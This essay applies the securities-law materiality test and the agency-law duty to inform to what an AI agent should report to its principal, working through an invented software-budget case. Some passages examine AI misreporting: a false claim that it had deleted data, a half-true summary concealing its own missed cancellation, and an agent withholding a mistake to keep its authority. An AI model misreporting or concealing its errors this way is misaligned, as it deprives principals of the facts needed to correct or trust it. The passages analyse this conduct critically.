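# The reasonable-investor materiality standard as a model for what an AI agent should tell its principal

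## The problem of deciding what an agent should tell its principal

United States securities law uses the test of materiality to determine which facts a company must get right when it speaks to investors. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor, an imagined person of ordinary good sense, would consider it important in making a decision. Accountants and auditors use nearly the same idea. The test addresses a problem that extends well beyond the stock market. When one party knows a great deal and another has to make a decision, somebody must choose which small part of that knowledge to pass on.

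This problem arises whenever a person or organisation (the principal) hands work to another (the agent). Legally, the principal must also keep a right of control, and both sides must agree to the arrangement. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, take this definition from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law of agency. An AI agent, meaning a language-model system that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a payment account, gives no such agreement. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, therefore hold that most AI agents today are not agents in the legal sense. The practical relationship is still close enough to use the same terms, because a person states a goal, the system chooses the means, and the person lives with the result.

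### Why delegation needs a rule for what comes back

A principal who is told everything saves little time by delegating, because she has to read it all. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) opens with the complaint of a user who supervises most of what an agent does and finds that the job takes several times longer than doing it alone. But a principal who is told nothing cannot correct a mistake or change an instruction that has stopped making sense, and she may not learn that there was anything to correct. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) treats it as a permanent feature of agency that the principal can tighten control only so far before delegating stops being worthwhile.

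She also can't count on noticing serious problems herself. Mittal and colleagues identified 23 kinds of failure in 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, then asked 73 experienced users to rate concrete scenarios. The failures they rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. These ratings reflect users' perceptions, since the study didn't measure how often they actually caught failures. People who had experienced a failure also rated it easier to spot than people who had only imagined it. The findings still count against leaving the principal to discover problems herself.

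*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring. Most busy people would choose event-triggered monitoring, but it works only if somebody has said which events count. The paper also uses "span of control", an old management term for the number of workers one manager can effectively supervise, to ask how many AI agents a person can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. The question is becoming practical. In a 2026 McKinsey survey cited in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), 40% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up agents in at least one business function, up from 27% the year before.

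Human agents mostly learn what to tell their principals by trial and error. A new bookkeeper mentions too much or too little, and her boss corrects her. An AI agent may start work with only a single sentence of instruction.

### Reporting, consulting and answering

An agent *reports* when it tells its principal about a matter without waiting for an answer, and *consults* when it puts a matter to her and waits for a decision before acting. People blur the two when they say "keep me in the loop." A report takes the principal time to read. A consultation also requires a decision from her and delays the work. An agent should report what its principal would want to know and consult her when the choice is hers to make. An agent that has already made an irreparable mistake has much to report but perhaps nothing to consult about. An agent that needs to know which of two names goes on an invoice has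 to consult, even though the matter is quite unimportant. Kolt also separates the two, treating the duty to provide facts as a matter of unequal information and the duty to seek clarification as a matter of the limits of the agent's authority.

Timing matters most when the agent cannot undo a step. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email, which is reversible, with sending one, deleting a database or executing a trade. A prompt, accurate report of an irreversible step may still come too late. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly argues that escalation, the engineers' usual word for passing a matter up to a person, can help with the response after an irreversible action but cannot replace a check beforehand. The 63 public documents about AI agents examined in that study were clearer about risk than about whom the system should tell, and when. Thirty clearly distinguished risky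 actions or conditions from safer ones, but only seven clearly described escalation, and 43 did so in part.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines consulting as suspending the agent until a higher authority responds. Wang and colleagues show that this can be wasteful. In their mathematical model, several agents share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Each agent lacks one piece of information. It can search old records for it, ask the person, or continue with the parts of the task that do not depend on it. The model attaches a penalty to delay, searching, interrupting and answering.

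Searching gets less attractive with each failure, because a failure suggests that the records do not hold the answer. If *p* is the chance that they do, and *α* the chance that a single search finds an answer that is there, then after *k* failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

With both *p* and *α* at one half, the first search has a 25% chance of success, the second about 17% and the third 10%, so at some point the agent should stop searching and ask. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask sooner, since it has to hold back only the step in question and can work on other things until the answer arrives. Because all the questions go to the same person, whose attention is limited, no rule that treats each task separately gives the best result. Across 864 simulated cases, the policy that Wang and colleagues propose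 cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask.

The model assumes, though, that the agent knows what it is missing and that the principal's answers are always right. It is a theory of consulting, and it doesn't help with reporting, where the agent already has a fact that the principal doesn't know she lacks.

A direct question is different because the principal has already decided that the matter interests her. If she asks whether any cancellations were late this year, the agent should answer truthfully whether the sum was $9 or $900. Securities law, however, applies materiality to false statements as well as omissions. Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule, forbids untrue statements of *material* fact, as *Materiality In Review* (Terrell, 2021) sets out. Applying this standard in full would excuse an AI agent's small lies. The part useful to an agent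 is the one about omissions, which concerns what to volunteer when nobody has asked.

### What materiality does, and why an instruction to an AI agent needs something like it

The term "material fact" is central to the main liability provisions of securities law. Terrell lists provisions covering registration statements, prospectuses, requests for shareholders' votes, tender offers and ordinary purchases and sales of securities. Under each, the company or person is liable for a material misstatement or omission, subject to various conditions, but not for a trivial one. In accounting, an error or omission in the financial statements is material if it would probably influence the judgment of a reasonable person relying on them. An auditor gives an opinion on whether the statements are free of material misstatement, which is much more achievable than finding every mistake. In all three fields,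 materiality limits how much writers have to state and readers have to read.

What a materiality filter lets through depends on the reader it is meant for. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 recorded AI incidents with what the companies involved told their investors. Disclosure covered two-thirds of system failures but only 2% of harms to social systems. The study's explanation is that companies tend to report harm to other people once it becomes a financial risk to the company. We would expect roughly this result from a test built around investors. For an AI agent, the reader would be the principal, who may care about things other than money.

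An open-ended instruction such as "Manage our software budget" does not specify which events the agent should report, just as a legislature cannot list every fact an investor might need. Riedl and Desai observe that law and computer science both struggle with under-specified instructions, and that the law fills the gap with implied authority, under which the agent may do what it reasonably understands the task to require. Implied authority covers what an agent may do but not what it should tell its principal, and materiality is one candidate standard for deciding that.

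### Who has proposed the transfer

The legal literature on materiality is large and includes half a century of court decisions since the Supreme Court settled the modern test. Work that applies the idea to AI agents is recent, and there is little of it. No published work appears to propose the reasonable-investor test itself as the rule for what an AI agent should report.

Kolt comes nearest to proposing a materiality standard for AI agents. He writes that it "seems reasonable" to require them to disclose material information to their users, but adds that it is unclear how to determine what an AI agent "knows" or "should know". He takes the requirement from agency law rather than securities law. Under agency law, a human agent must make reasonable efforts to pass on certain facts. Cheong and colleagues start from the same duty and conclude that AI agents cannot reliably fulfil it, because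 it depends on the agent having dependable access to its own internal states. In one of their examples, an agent assured a researcher that it had deleted certain names. It had removed them from a memory file, but they were still in the text of the current session. The objection is serious for facts about the agent's own conduct, but it has less force for information the agent can read, such as a supplier's price notice in an inbox.

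Other authors borrow from related areas of law. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) proposed using legal standards, chiefly the fiduciary's duty to act for another's benefit, to convey human expectations to AI. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, use agency law to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look to software engineering for ways to do both. The "disclosure problem" in their 2025 paper concerns third parties, who need to know whom an agent is acting for. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies a duty of candour to the developers of AI assistants.

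Technical work approaches the problem through testing. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) turns five agency-law duties into events that a program can check in a negotiation log, such as whether the agent asks before exceeding its authority and whether it misreports an offer to its principal. The five duties cover consulting and honesty, but not volunteering important facts. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) comes closer to that duty by describing the kinds of information a customer-service agent should disclose to its user. More private reasoning does not by itself get this information to the user. In the paper's tests, four models had to use a separate thinking tool, and all four completed fewer retail tasks (GPT-5 fell from about 75% to 70%), though results on other tasks were mixed.

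### The subscriptions case

An invented example will serve to compare the possible rules. A firm of 40 people spends $400,000 a year on software. Its owner has put an AI agent in charge of the budget, with authority to pay, renew and cancel. In one month the agent meets six matters:

1. A supplier overcharged the firm by $60 and has already refunded the money.
2. The price of a $40,000 contract is going up by $1,600.
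3. A supplier is moving the firm's data abroad, at no change in price.
4. There is a 5% chance that the maker of the $40,000 product will withdraw it, which would cost the firm $150,000.
5. The agent itself missed a cancellation date, which cost $900.
6. A contract is due for renewal with a supplier the owner once said she dislikes.

Ranking these matters by money only partly settles what the agent should report. The overcharge is 0.015% of the budget and the price rise 0.4%. The possible withdrawal has an expected cost of $7,500 (5% of $150,000), nearly five times the price rise, but nineteen times out of twenty a warning would be about something that never happens. The missed cancellation cost less than the price rise, but it bears on whether the owner should keep trusting the agent. The data move and the disliked supplier have no obvious price. The matters are also connected, since an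 owner deciding whether to accept the higher price would want to know that the product might be withdrawn.

They also differ in what the agent can still do. It can consult its principal about the renewal before signing, but the refund and the missed cancellation are over, so it can only decide whether to mention them.

### Five rules, and what divides them

Under the reasonable-investor test, the agent would report whatever a sensible person in the principal's position would probably consider important. The Supreme Court set out this test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) and applied it to uncertain events in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Under the agency-law duty, the agent would instead report what its particular principal would wish to know. Under a value-of-information rule, it would report news when the resulting improvement in the principal's decision is worth more than the attention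 the news takes up. A fixed list names the reportable events in advance, as Form 8-K does for American public companies. Auditors use graded thresholds, setting several levels of size in advance, including a lower working level to catch small errors that add up and a floor below which errors don't need to be recorded.

Several problems affect the choice among these rules. One is overload, because an owner who is told about every $60 refund may stop reading before the notice about data moving abroad arrives. Another is self-serving judgment, since under most of these rules the agent that missed the cancellation also decides whether the miss was important. If two competent people would disagree about whether the owner needs the notice about data moving abroad, "what a reasonable person would consider important" may have no definite meaning. Hindsight also makes enforcement harder, because a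 5% risk that the agent left out will look like an obvious omission once the product has gone.

The last question is whether language models can make the judgment at all. Even with a fixed list, the agent must recognise a listed event when it occurs. Under the other rules, it must also connect pieces of information, such as a renewal notice that arrives today and a remark the owner made about the supplier months ago.

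## The reasonable-investor test and the case for borrowing it

The modern test of materiality comes from a lawsuit over a takeover. In February 1969 National Industries bought 34% of the voting shares of TSC Industries from TSC's founder and his family. The founder and his son resigned from the board, and five National nominees joined it. That October the board, with the National nominees abstaining, approved a plan to liquidate TSC and sell everything it owned to National. TSC's shareholders would receive National preferred shares and warrants, which are rights to buy a company's ordinary shares at a fixed price. The two companies sent the shareholders a joint proxy statement, the document in which management asks for their votes, and the deal went through. One TSC shareholder, Northway, sued, claiming that the proxy statement left out facts about how far National already controlled TSC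 and how good the terms were.

### The test in TSC v. Northway

Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 14a-9, a proxy statement must not leave out a material fact if the omission would make the rest misleading. Northway's claim depended on the meaning of "material", which the lower courts disagreed about. Mayhall (1977), in *Materiality Under the Anti-Fraud Provisions of the Federal Securities Acts*, found three tests in their decisions. Some judges treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. Others followed the common law of fraud and required that a reasonable person *would* attach importance to it. A few wanted proof that the plaintiff would have acted differently had he known the truth. Mayhall suspected that these few had confused materiality with reliance, the separate question of whether the plaintiff acted on what he was led to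 believe.

The Court of Appeals treated an omitted fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" think it important, and ruled for Northway on several omissions without a trial. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). For a missing fact to be material, it required a "substantial likelihood" that the fact would seem important to a reasonable shareholder who was choosing how to vote. The justices thought that "might" covered too many remote possibilities, and that managers afraid of damages would bury shareholders in trivia.

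A shareholder has to prove only that the missing fact would probably have played a real part in her thinking, not that it would have changed her vote. A weakness in the deal can be material even if she would have weighed it carefully and still voted yes. The Court chose this standard partly because nobody can establish afterwards how a vote would have gone. Management controls what goes into the proxy statement, so the Court thought it fair to resolve such doubts in favour of the shareholders.

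The Court also described a material fact as one whose disclosure is substantially likely to have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information" in the eyes of a reasonable investor. Materiality therefore depends on what information the reader already has. Northway complained that the proxy statement did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board, or that National's executive vice president chaired its executive committee. But the same document disclosed that National owned 34% of TSC, that nobody else owned more than 10%, that five of the ten directors were National nominees, and what jobs those nominees held at National. Given these disclosures, reasonable people could disagree about whether the two chairmanships mattered. In a footnote, the Court added that omitting the 34% stake and the five nominees would have been materially misleading as a matter of law, even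 if National did not in fact control TSC.

### The price of the warrants

Northway's complaint about the terms shows that the test can be hard to apply even when everyone agrees on the figures. An investment bank had advised that the exchange was fair, and the proxy statement gave a "substantial premium" over the market value of TSC's shares as one of the bank's reasons. A shareholder could work out the premium from a table of closing prices for November 7, 1969. Each TSC preferred share, trading at $12, would be exchanged for 0.6 of a National preferred share, worth $9.98, and one warrant, worth $5.25, for a total of $15.23. Each common share, trading at $13.25, would be exchanged for half a National preferred share and one and a half warrants, together worth $16.19.

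The bank, however, had valued the warrants at about $3.50, not $5.25, and the proxy statement did not mention the lower value. Only 487,000 warrants were then outstanding, and National was about to issue roughly 2.6 million more. At $3.50 the premium was much smaller, especially on the common shares, whose holders would receive more warrants.

| Prices used | Premium on preferred shares | Premium on common shares |
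|---|---|---|
| November 7, warrants at $5.25 | $3.23 (27%) | $2.94 (22%) |
| November 7, warrants at $3.50 | $1.48 (12%) | $0.31 (2%) |
| October 9, warrants at $3.50 | $2.10 (19%) | $1.62 (14%) |

Few people would call a 2% premium substantial, and the Court of Appeals concluded that the companies had published the good news and left out the bad. The Supreme Court was less certain. The bank already knew about the $3.50 when it called the exchange fair, so its letter giving that figure did not change its opinion. TSC's share price had also risen between October 9, when the companies set the exchange ratio, and November 7. The companies argued that the market had already heard about the generous terms. If so, the October prices were the right ones to use, and the premium was 19% or 14%. The Court could not call either premium insubstantial.

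It still did not declare the omission immaterial. A shareholder using the November table might have expected 27% when the true figure was closer to 19%. A trial would have to determine whether he would have made that calculation and whether the difference would have mattered to him. A judge can settle materiality without a trial only when an omission is so obviously important that reasonable minds could not differ.

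### Basic v. Levinson and events that may never happen

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) the U.S. Supreme Court had to apply the test to a merger that might have come to nothing, rather than to a settled fact such as an omitted price or shareholding. Combustion Engineering began talking to the officers of Basic Incorporated, a maker of heat-resistant materials for the steel industry, in September 1976. Basic then issued three denials. In October 1977 a Cleveland newspaper reported its president as saying that no merger negotiations were under way and that the company knew no reason for the heavy trading in its shares. In September 1978 Basic told the New York Stock Exchange, in answer to an inquiry, that management knew of no development that would explain the trading. It repeated this to its shareholders in a report that November. Six weeks later its board endorsed an offer from Combustion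 of $46 a share. People who had sold their shares in the meantime sued.

Basic asked the Court to rule that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides reach an "agreement-in-principle" on price and structure. The Court rejected three arguments for this rule. The first was that early talks often collapse, so news of them could give investors false hope. Quoting another court, the justices replied that this "assumes that investors are nitwits" who cannot understand that a merger may fail. The second was that secrecy helps deals succeed, because a buyer may walk away if publicity attracts rival bidders. The Court answered that this might affect whether and when a company has to speak, but not whether investors would find the news significant. The third was that managers can follow a clear line more easily than a standard that requires judgment. The Court agreed, but said convenience did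 not justify a rule that makes one event decisive, because any such rule will include some unimportant talks or exclude some important ones.

The Supreme Court also rejected the opposite shortcut, the Court of Appeals' reasoning that Basic's denial of the talks was enough to make them material. It held that a plaintiff must show more, because a false statement about an insignificant matter does not make the matter significant.

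The Court rejected both rules and adopted the probability-magnitude test, which a lower court had stated twenty years earlier. Under this test, the materiality of an uncertain event depends on a balance between how probable it is and how large it would be for the company as a whole. A court can judge the probability of a merger from board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations between the principals. It can judge the magnitude from the size of the two companies and the premium shareholders might receive. A takeover is the most important thing that can happen to a small company, because the company ceases to exist, so talks about one can become material early, when they are still quite likely to fail.

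"Substantial likelihood" in the TSC test describes how sure we must be that a reasonable investor would care, while the probability in *Basic* is the chance that the event happens. An unlikely event can therefore pass the test easily if nearly every reasonable investor would want to know about it. The Court spoke of balancing probability and magnitude but gave no formula, so it did not adopt an economist's expected-value comparison.

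Lower-court decisions cited in the opinion suggest where the balance falls. One court found negotiations material although a merger was not yet probable, because the merger was expected to increase earnings per share by a very large amount. Another found them material four months before any agreement in principle. But a court held that an offer to negotiate was immaterial when the target never acknowledged it and the bidder withdrew it two days later.

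In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the company proposed a different cutoff, statistical significance. *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws* (2011), by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the case. Matrixx made about 70% of its sales from a cold remedy called Zicam. Doctors had told the company that some users had lost their sense of smell, and nine users or groups of users had filed lawsuits. Matrixx disclosed none of this, and when the press reported the story, Matrixx called the suggestion of a link between Zicam and loss of smell "completely unfounded and misleading". In court it argued that the doctors' reports were too few to be statistically significant and so could not be material.

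The justices unanimously disagreed. Doctors and regulators sometimes act on evidence that isn't statistically significant, and the Court saw no reason why investors would not do the same, as Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test For Federal Securities Law Claims* (2011) recounts. The Court didn't hold that every complaint about a drug is material, since people who take any drug will sometimes fall ill for other reasons. Something more has to suggest a link, and this can come from the source, content or context of the reports.

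### Why the test might suit an agent

An agent needs a standard it can apply without asking, because asking the owner of the software budget whether she wants to hear about a supplier's price rise already tells her about it. The reasonable-investor test meets this need because it is objective. The agent doesn't have to guess the owner's mood or personality, and it can't excuse an omission by saying it sincerely thought the matter unimportant. Another manager or a second AI system can check the agent's judgment against the same facts, which would be difficult if the test depended on what the owner later claimed she would have wanted.

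The test also ties materiality to decisions. An agent that reads a firm's supplier correspondence will find many curious facts, most of which have no bearing on anything the owner could do. The agent can filter these out by asking what she would weigh in a particular choice. It does not have to predict what she would choose, which is much harder and which the TSC Court thought impossible to establish even afterward.

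The total mix gives the agent a reason to leave out what its principal already knows. If a supplier sends its price notice to both the agent and the owner, a second notice from the agent adds almost nothing. The total mix can also give the agent a reason to report a fact of little interest by itself, because something the owner learned last week may have made it important. A rule based only on the size of each matter would not account for this.

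The standard also comes with fifty years of cases, so a developer writing instructions for an agent could draw on hundreds of disputes in which judges had to explain why some fact did or did not matter. I would not put too much weight on the Supreme Court's decisions, because they contain few final answers. The Court left the warrants for a trial, sent *Basic* back to the lower courts, and in *Matrixx* decided only that the shareholders' allegations were enough for the lawsuit to continue. The lower courts' merger cases are more useful as examples because they cover different stages of negotiation.

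Lastly, the TSC Court's reason for favouring shareholders in cases of doubt applies at least as well to AI agents. TSC's managers decided what went into the proxy statement, and an agent that handles all correspondence with suppliers decides what its principal sees. If doubt about a fact's importance excused omitting it, whoever held the information would benefit from leaving things unclear.

### A threshold without a duty to speak

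A company may be free to withhold even a highly material fact. The Supreme Court noted in *Basic* that silence is not misleading under Rule 10b-5 unless there is a duty to disclose, and that "no comment" generally counts as silence. The company in that case erred by issuing denials. In *Matrixx*, the Court confirmed that companies can limit what they must disclose by limiting what they say.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids, including a heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of nearly 3%. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule that would limit the sulphur in shipping fuel to 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers were taking less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined,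 and its share price fell 41%. An investor argued that Macquarie had been obliged to warn of the danger because Item 303, an SEC rule, requires companies to disclose known trends likely to have a material effect on their business.

The justices unanimously held that breaking Item 303 was not enough for a private claim under the part of Rule 10b-5 at issue. That part covers lies and half-truths (statements that are accurate as far as they go but leave out something critical), but not pure omissions, where a company says nothing. The SEC can still enforce Item 303. In *Disasters and Disclosures*, Langevoort (2019) had already complained that the duty to reveal known risks before a corporate disaster comes down to wordplay, because it depends on whether the company has said enough to make its silence misleading.

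Under this rule, an agent that lost $900 by missing a cancellation date would not have to tell its principal, but people wouldn't hire a bookkeeper on those terms.

The duty to speak can come from somewhere else, with materiality deciding only what the duty covers. Agency law provides such a duty, and an owner can also create one by instruction. Securities law sometimes works this way too. Item 303 requires companies to volunteer information, and the word "material" in it determines which trends they must mention. The Supreme Court also kept the two questions separate in *Basic*, warning that they would merge if the standard of materiality changed with the speaker's duty. Materiality can therefore be used in a duty to volunteer facts. But much of the case law becomes less helpful, because judges in Rule 10b-5 cases were deciding whether a fact was needed to correct something a company had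 said.

The half-truth rule is also worth keeping, because agents write summaries all the time. Suppose the agent in charge of the software budget tells the owner at the end of the month that it "processed all renewals and cancellations". If the missed cancellation is material, that statement is a half-truth, even though the agent did eventually process the cancellation.

### Who the reasonable investor is

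Legal scholars have long complained that nobody knows whom the reasonable investor describes. Lin (2015), in *Reasonable Investor(s)*, calls the figure a "convenient fiction". He argues that regulators treat all investors as identically reasonable when real investors differ greatly, and that the mismatch frustrates both investors and regulators. Rose (2021), in *The “Reasonable Investor” of Federal Securities Law*, compares the figure with the reasonable person courts use to judge carelessness in accident cases. The TSC Court had relied on that resemblance when it left materiality to juries. Rose thinks the differences matter more, and that the investor version creates uncertainty that is "both greater and more pernicious".

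*Who is the "reasonable investor"?* finds signs in two 2016 cases that courts may give more weight to how sophisticated the investors in a particular market are. What counts as important could then differ between a buyer of complicated bonds and a person saving for retirement. *Finfluencers and the Reasonable Retail Investor* concerns a 2023 decision that allowed some fraud claims to proceed against Ryan Cohen, an activist investor with a large social-media following. The phrase "reasonable retail investor" already describes a narrower class of reader than "reasonable investor" does. According to *The Reasonable Investor and Climate-Related Information*, the idea of who a reasonable investor is is also changing as more of the financial world asks for information about climate risk.

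These criticisms are weaker when the reader is one person, because there is much less uncertainty about the reader. A public company has to imagine a typical investor because it sends the same document to thousands of strangers. An AI agent usually knows whom it works for, so it can judge what a sensible person *in this owner's position* would consider important, given the size of her firm, the kind of data it holds and the promises it has made to clients.

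Asking what a reasonable person in the owner's position would want to know creates a new difficulty, because somebody has to decide how much of the real owner goes into her "position". Her legal obligations clearly belong there, but her dislike of a particular supplier may not, since a sensible stranger running the same firm wouldn't share it. If we include every preference she has, we are just asking what she herself would want, but if we include too few, the agent will ignore things it knows she cares about.

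Imagining a reasonable person is still useful, because an agent on its first day may know almost nothing about its principal and has to start from what most sensible people would care about. The company that develops the agent must also set one standard for a very large number of users it will never meet, much like a company writing to its shareholders. The reasonable person works better as a starting point that the agent corrects as it learns than as the final standard for what a known individual should hear.

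A court can usually work out the total mix of information available to investors, because most of it was public. An agent has more difficulty, because some of what its owner knows is in her head, or in phone calls and emails that the agent can't read. If the agent can't tell whether she already knows a fact, it should usually mention it briefly, given the Court's preference for resolving doubts in favour of the person who lacks the information.

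### Public disclosure and private reports

When a company tells its investors something, it also tells its competitors. Basic's lawyers had reason to worry about a bidding war, and stock exchange rules allow a company to delay an announcement for a valid business purpose. An agent normally reports only to its principal, who can learn that a supplier is in difficulty without the supplier's other customers finding out. The best excuse for corporate silence therefore mostly doesn't apply to an agent.

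The difference also affects how high the threshold should be. The TSC Court rejected "might consider important" because it feared that companies would face excessive liability for trivial omissions and that managers would flood shareholders with trivia to avoid it. An AI agent doesn't pay damages, so the fear of liability has little force unless the agent's developer becomes liable for what it leaves out. Without that liability, the only reason for a high threshold is the reader's limited attention. This could justify a somewhat lower threshold for agents than for companies.

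Another part of *TSC* supports the same conclusion. Purchases by National and a mutual fund with close ties to it made up 8.5% of reported trading in National's stock over the relevant period. Northway argued that shareholders should have been told, because the purchases suggested price manipulation. The Supreme Court held that, without manipulation, leaving out the purchases misled nobody. That makes sense for a public company, which could start a damaging rumour by publishing innocent facts that look bad. In a private report the harm is much smaller, and the agent may be wrong about what is innocent. If two invoices from different suppliers carry the same bank account number, the owner would probably want to know, even if the agent has found an explanation it accepts.

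The owner can also reply to a private report. If she says she doesn't want to hear about price rises below $2,000, the agent can leave them out of later reports. A shareholder reading a proxy statement has no comparable way to change the next one.

### The six matters

In the subscriptions case, let us assume that the agent has a duty to report material matters and that the reader is a sensible owner of a 40-person firm. The $60 overcharge is not material because the supplier has returned the money and the owner has nothing to decide. If it were the supplier's fifth such error, the total mix of information would be different, and she might reconsider using that supplier.

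The $1,600 price rise is a closer call, and reasonable people could disagree about it, as they could about the warrants. The rise adds 4% to the price of the contract, which matters to anyone deciding whether to renew it, but the owner has handed that decision to the agent. The increase alone probably isn't large enough to make a sensible owner want to take the decision back.

They would be less likely to differ about the withdrawal of the same product. A loss of $150,000 is more than a third of the firm's annual software budget, and the owner could still act on a warning, for instance by asking for a shorter contract or looking for a replacement. The 5% probability is low compared with the chances of success in merger talks that courts have found material. Following *Matrixx*, the agent should consider where the figure comes from. An announcement by the maker that it is reviewing the product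 deserves more weight than an anonymous forum post. If the evidence is credible, the risk is probably material, and the agent should report it along with its probability and the price rise. Like Basic's shareholders, the owner can understand that the product will most likely survive.

The data move shows the advantage of a test that doesn't depend on money. The price stays the same, so a rule based on cost would not require the agent to report the move. A sensible owner whose supplier holds payroll records or client files would want to know which country they are stored in, because the move could affect her legal obligations or break a promise to a client. The move is material unless the data are trivial or she has already agreed to the new location.

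The missed cancellation cost 0.2% of the budget, and the owner has no decision left to make about that contract. But the owner can decide at any time whether to leave the agent in charge, much as an investor can decide whether to keep her shares. The mistake is therefore probably material despite its size, and SAB 99, the SEC staff's guidance on small misstatements, supports looking beyond the amount. The agent's own involvement does not lower the threshold. In *Basic* the Supreme Court refused to vary the standard according to whether insiders had profited, although it accepted that insiders' trading could be evidence that they thought a fact important. Similarly, if an agent hesitates to mention its mistake because the owner might take away its authority, that hesitation is evidence that the agent thinks the mistake important.

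The test does worst on the renewal with the disliked supplier. A sensible stranger in the owner's position would see an ordinary contract at an ordinary price and have no reason to think further about it. But the owner had told the agent how she felt about the supplier, so she would be justifiably annoyed to find out six months later that the agent had signed the renewal.

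## The agency-law duty to tell this principal what they would wish to know

Agency law handles the renewal with the disliked supplier better. A human agent has to inform one particular principal, so her stated likes and dislikes count. Section 8.11 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* sets out this duty. American courts rely heavily on the Restatement, although it is not a statute. DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, notes that even the seven states with statutes covering much of agency law often reach the same results as the rest.

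### What section 8.11 requires

Under section 8.11, an agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the agent knows, has reason to know or should know. The duty applies only if the agent knows or has reason to know that the principal would wish to have the facts, or if they are material to the agent's duties. The principal can tell the agent that she doesn't want a particular kind of information. The agent must withhold a fact if passing it on would violate a superior duty to somebody else.

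The corresponding section of the 1958 *Restatement (Second)*, which DeMott (2003) reproduces in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, covered relevant information that the agent had notice the principal "would desire to have". Section 8.11 adds, as an alternative, facts material to the agent's duties. An agent that doesn't know what its principal wants can therefore still use the job she gave it to decide what to tell her.

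DeMott, who led the drafting of the third Restatement, illustrates the three degrees of knowledge with an example. Dora is selling a house for Henry. She lives nearby and knows that high winds damage buildings in the neighbourhood, so she has reason to know that Henry's house is at risk, even if nobody has told her. If she notices small piles of sawdust around the foundations and doesn't look further, she has reason to know that the house probably has termites. If inspecting the house was part of her job and she never did it, she *should* know about the termites even though she hasn't seen the sawdust.

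These distinctions carry over to software fairly well. An AI agent knows what is in a price notice it has just read. If it has read that a manufacturer is closing the department that maintains a product, it has reason to know that the product may be withdrawn. If its job includes tracking cancellation dates, it should know the cancellation date in a contract even if it never opened the contract. A notice it read last month that is no longer in its working context is harder to classify. But if the notice is still in the firm's files and checking them is part of the job, the agent should know about it.

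Where the agent learned the fact generally makes no difference. In an English case that DeMott discusses, a company secretary attended a relative's funeral and heard a solicitor read out a document that affected the company's shares. The court refused to treat the company as knowing what the secretary had heard, because he wasn't there on its behalf. Most American courts would ask only whether the fact was material to his duties, unless he had learned it in confidence. An AI agent that finds a supplier's bankruptcy filing while researching something else for the owner should therefore tell her.

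Confidentiality could matter more for AI agents than for most human ones, because one developer's system may serve both a supplier and its customers. Suppose an agent working for the supplier learns that a product is about to be withdrawn. The agent managing a customer's budget may run on the same model, but it shouldn't have access to this information, and if it gets some of it anyway, the duty to the supplier may take priority over the duty to inform the customer. DeMott gives the similar case of a lawyer who learns something from one client that would be useful to another.

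### Imputation

When an agent keeps quiet about a fact, the principal can be harmed both because she doesn't know it and because the law may treat her as if she did. Under the rule of imputation, a principal bears the legal consequences of knowing whatever her agent knows, if it is material to the agent's duties, whether or not the agent told her.

DeMott illustrates the rule with Isabella, an art collector who hires Bernard to buy land for a museum. Before the sale closes, Bernard learns that a third person, Maisie, has an unrecorded claim on the land. He says nothing and completes the purchase. Because the law imputes Bernard's knowledge to Isabella, she owns the land subject to Maisie's claim, just as she would if she had known about it herself.

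Imputing Bernard's knowledge to Isabella seems hard on her, but without the rule she could gain by hiring agents who kept bad news from her. Bernard may have feared that she would abandon the purchase and he would lose his fee. He may also have understood that she preferred not to know. Maisie would have great difficulty proving any private understanding between them, and imputation means that she doesn't have to. A principal is also responsible for facts that her agent had reason to know, because otherwise agents would benefit from ignoring signs such as the sawdust.

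Imputation, the rule that treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows, does not help an agent against its own principal. DeMott describes *Zendejas v. Redman* (2016), in which a father hired an agent to find a horse for his son, a championship rider. The agent withheld material facts about the horse's history and did not mention that he was also acting for its seller. The horse proved untrainable, and the father sued. The agent argued that the father could not have relied on his statements, since the agent's knowledge was imputed to the father. The court rejected this argument because imputation protects outsiders who deal with the principal through the agent.

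It is uncertain whether courts will impute an AI agent's knowledge to its user, because the rule depends on a legal relationship that an AI agent may be unable to enter. The owner of the software budget faces a similar practical risk either way. A supplier that sends notice of a data move to the address the firm gave it will reasonably believe that it has told the firm. If a client later complains that its records are abroad, "my agent read the notice but I didn't" is a weak reply. The owner therefore needs to hear about some facts because other people will act as if she already knows them, which is a reason for reporting that the securities materiality standard does not supply.

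### Agents who did not tell

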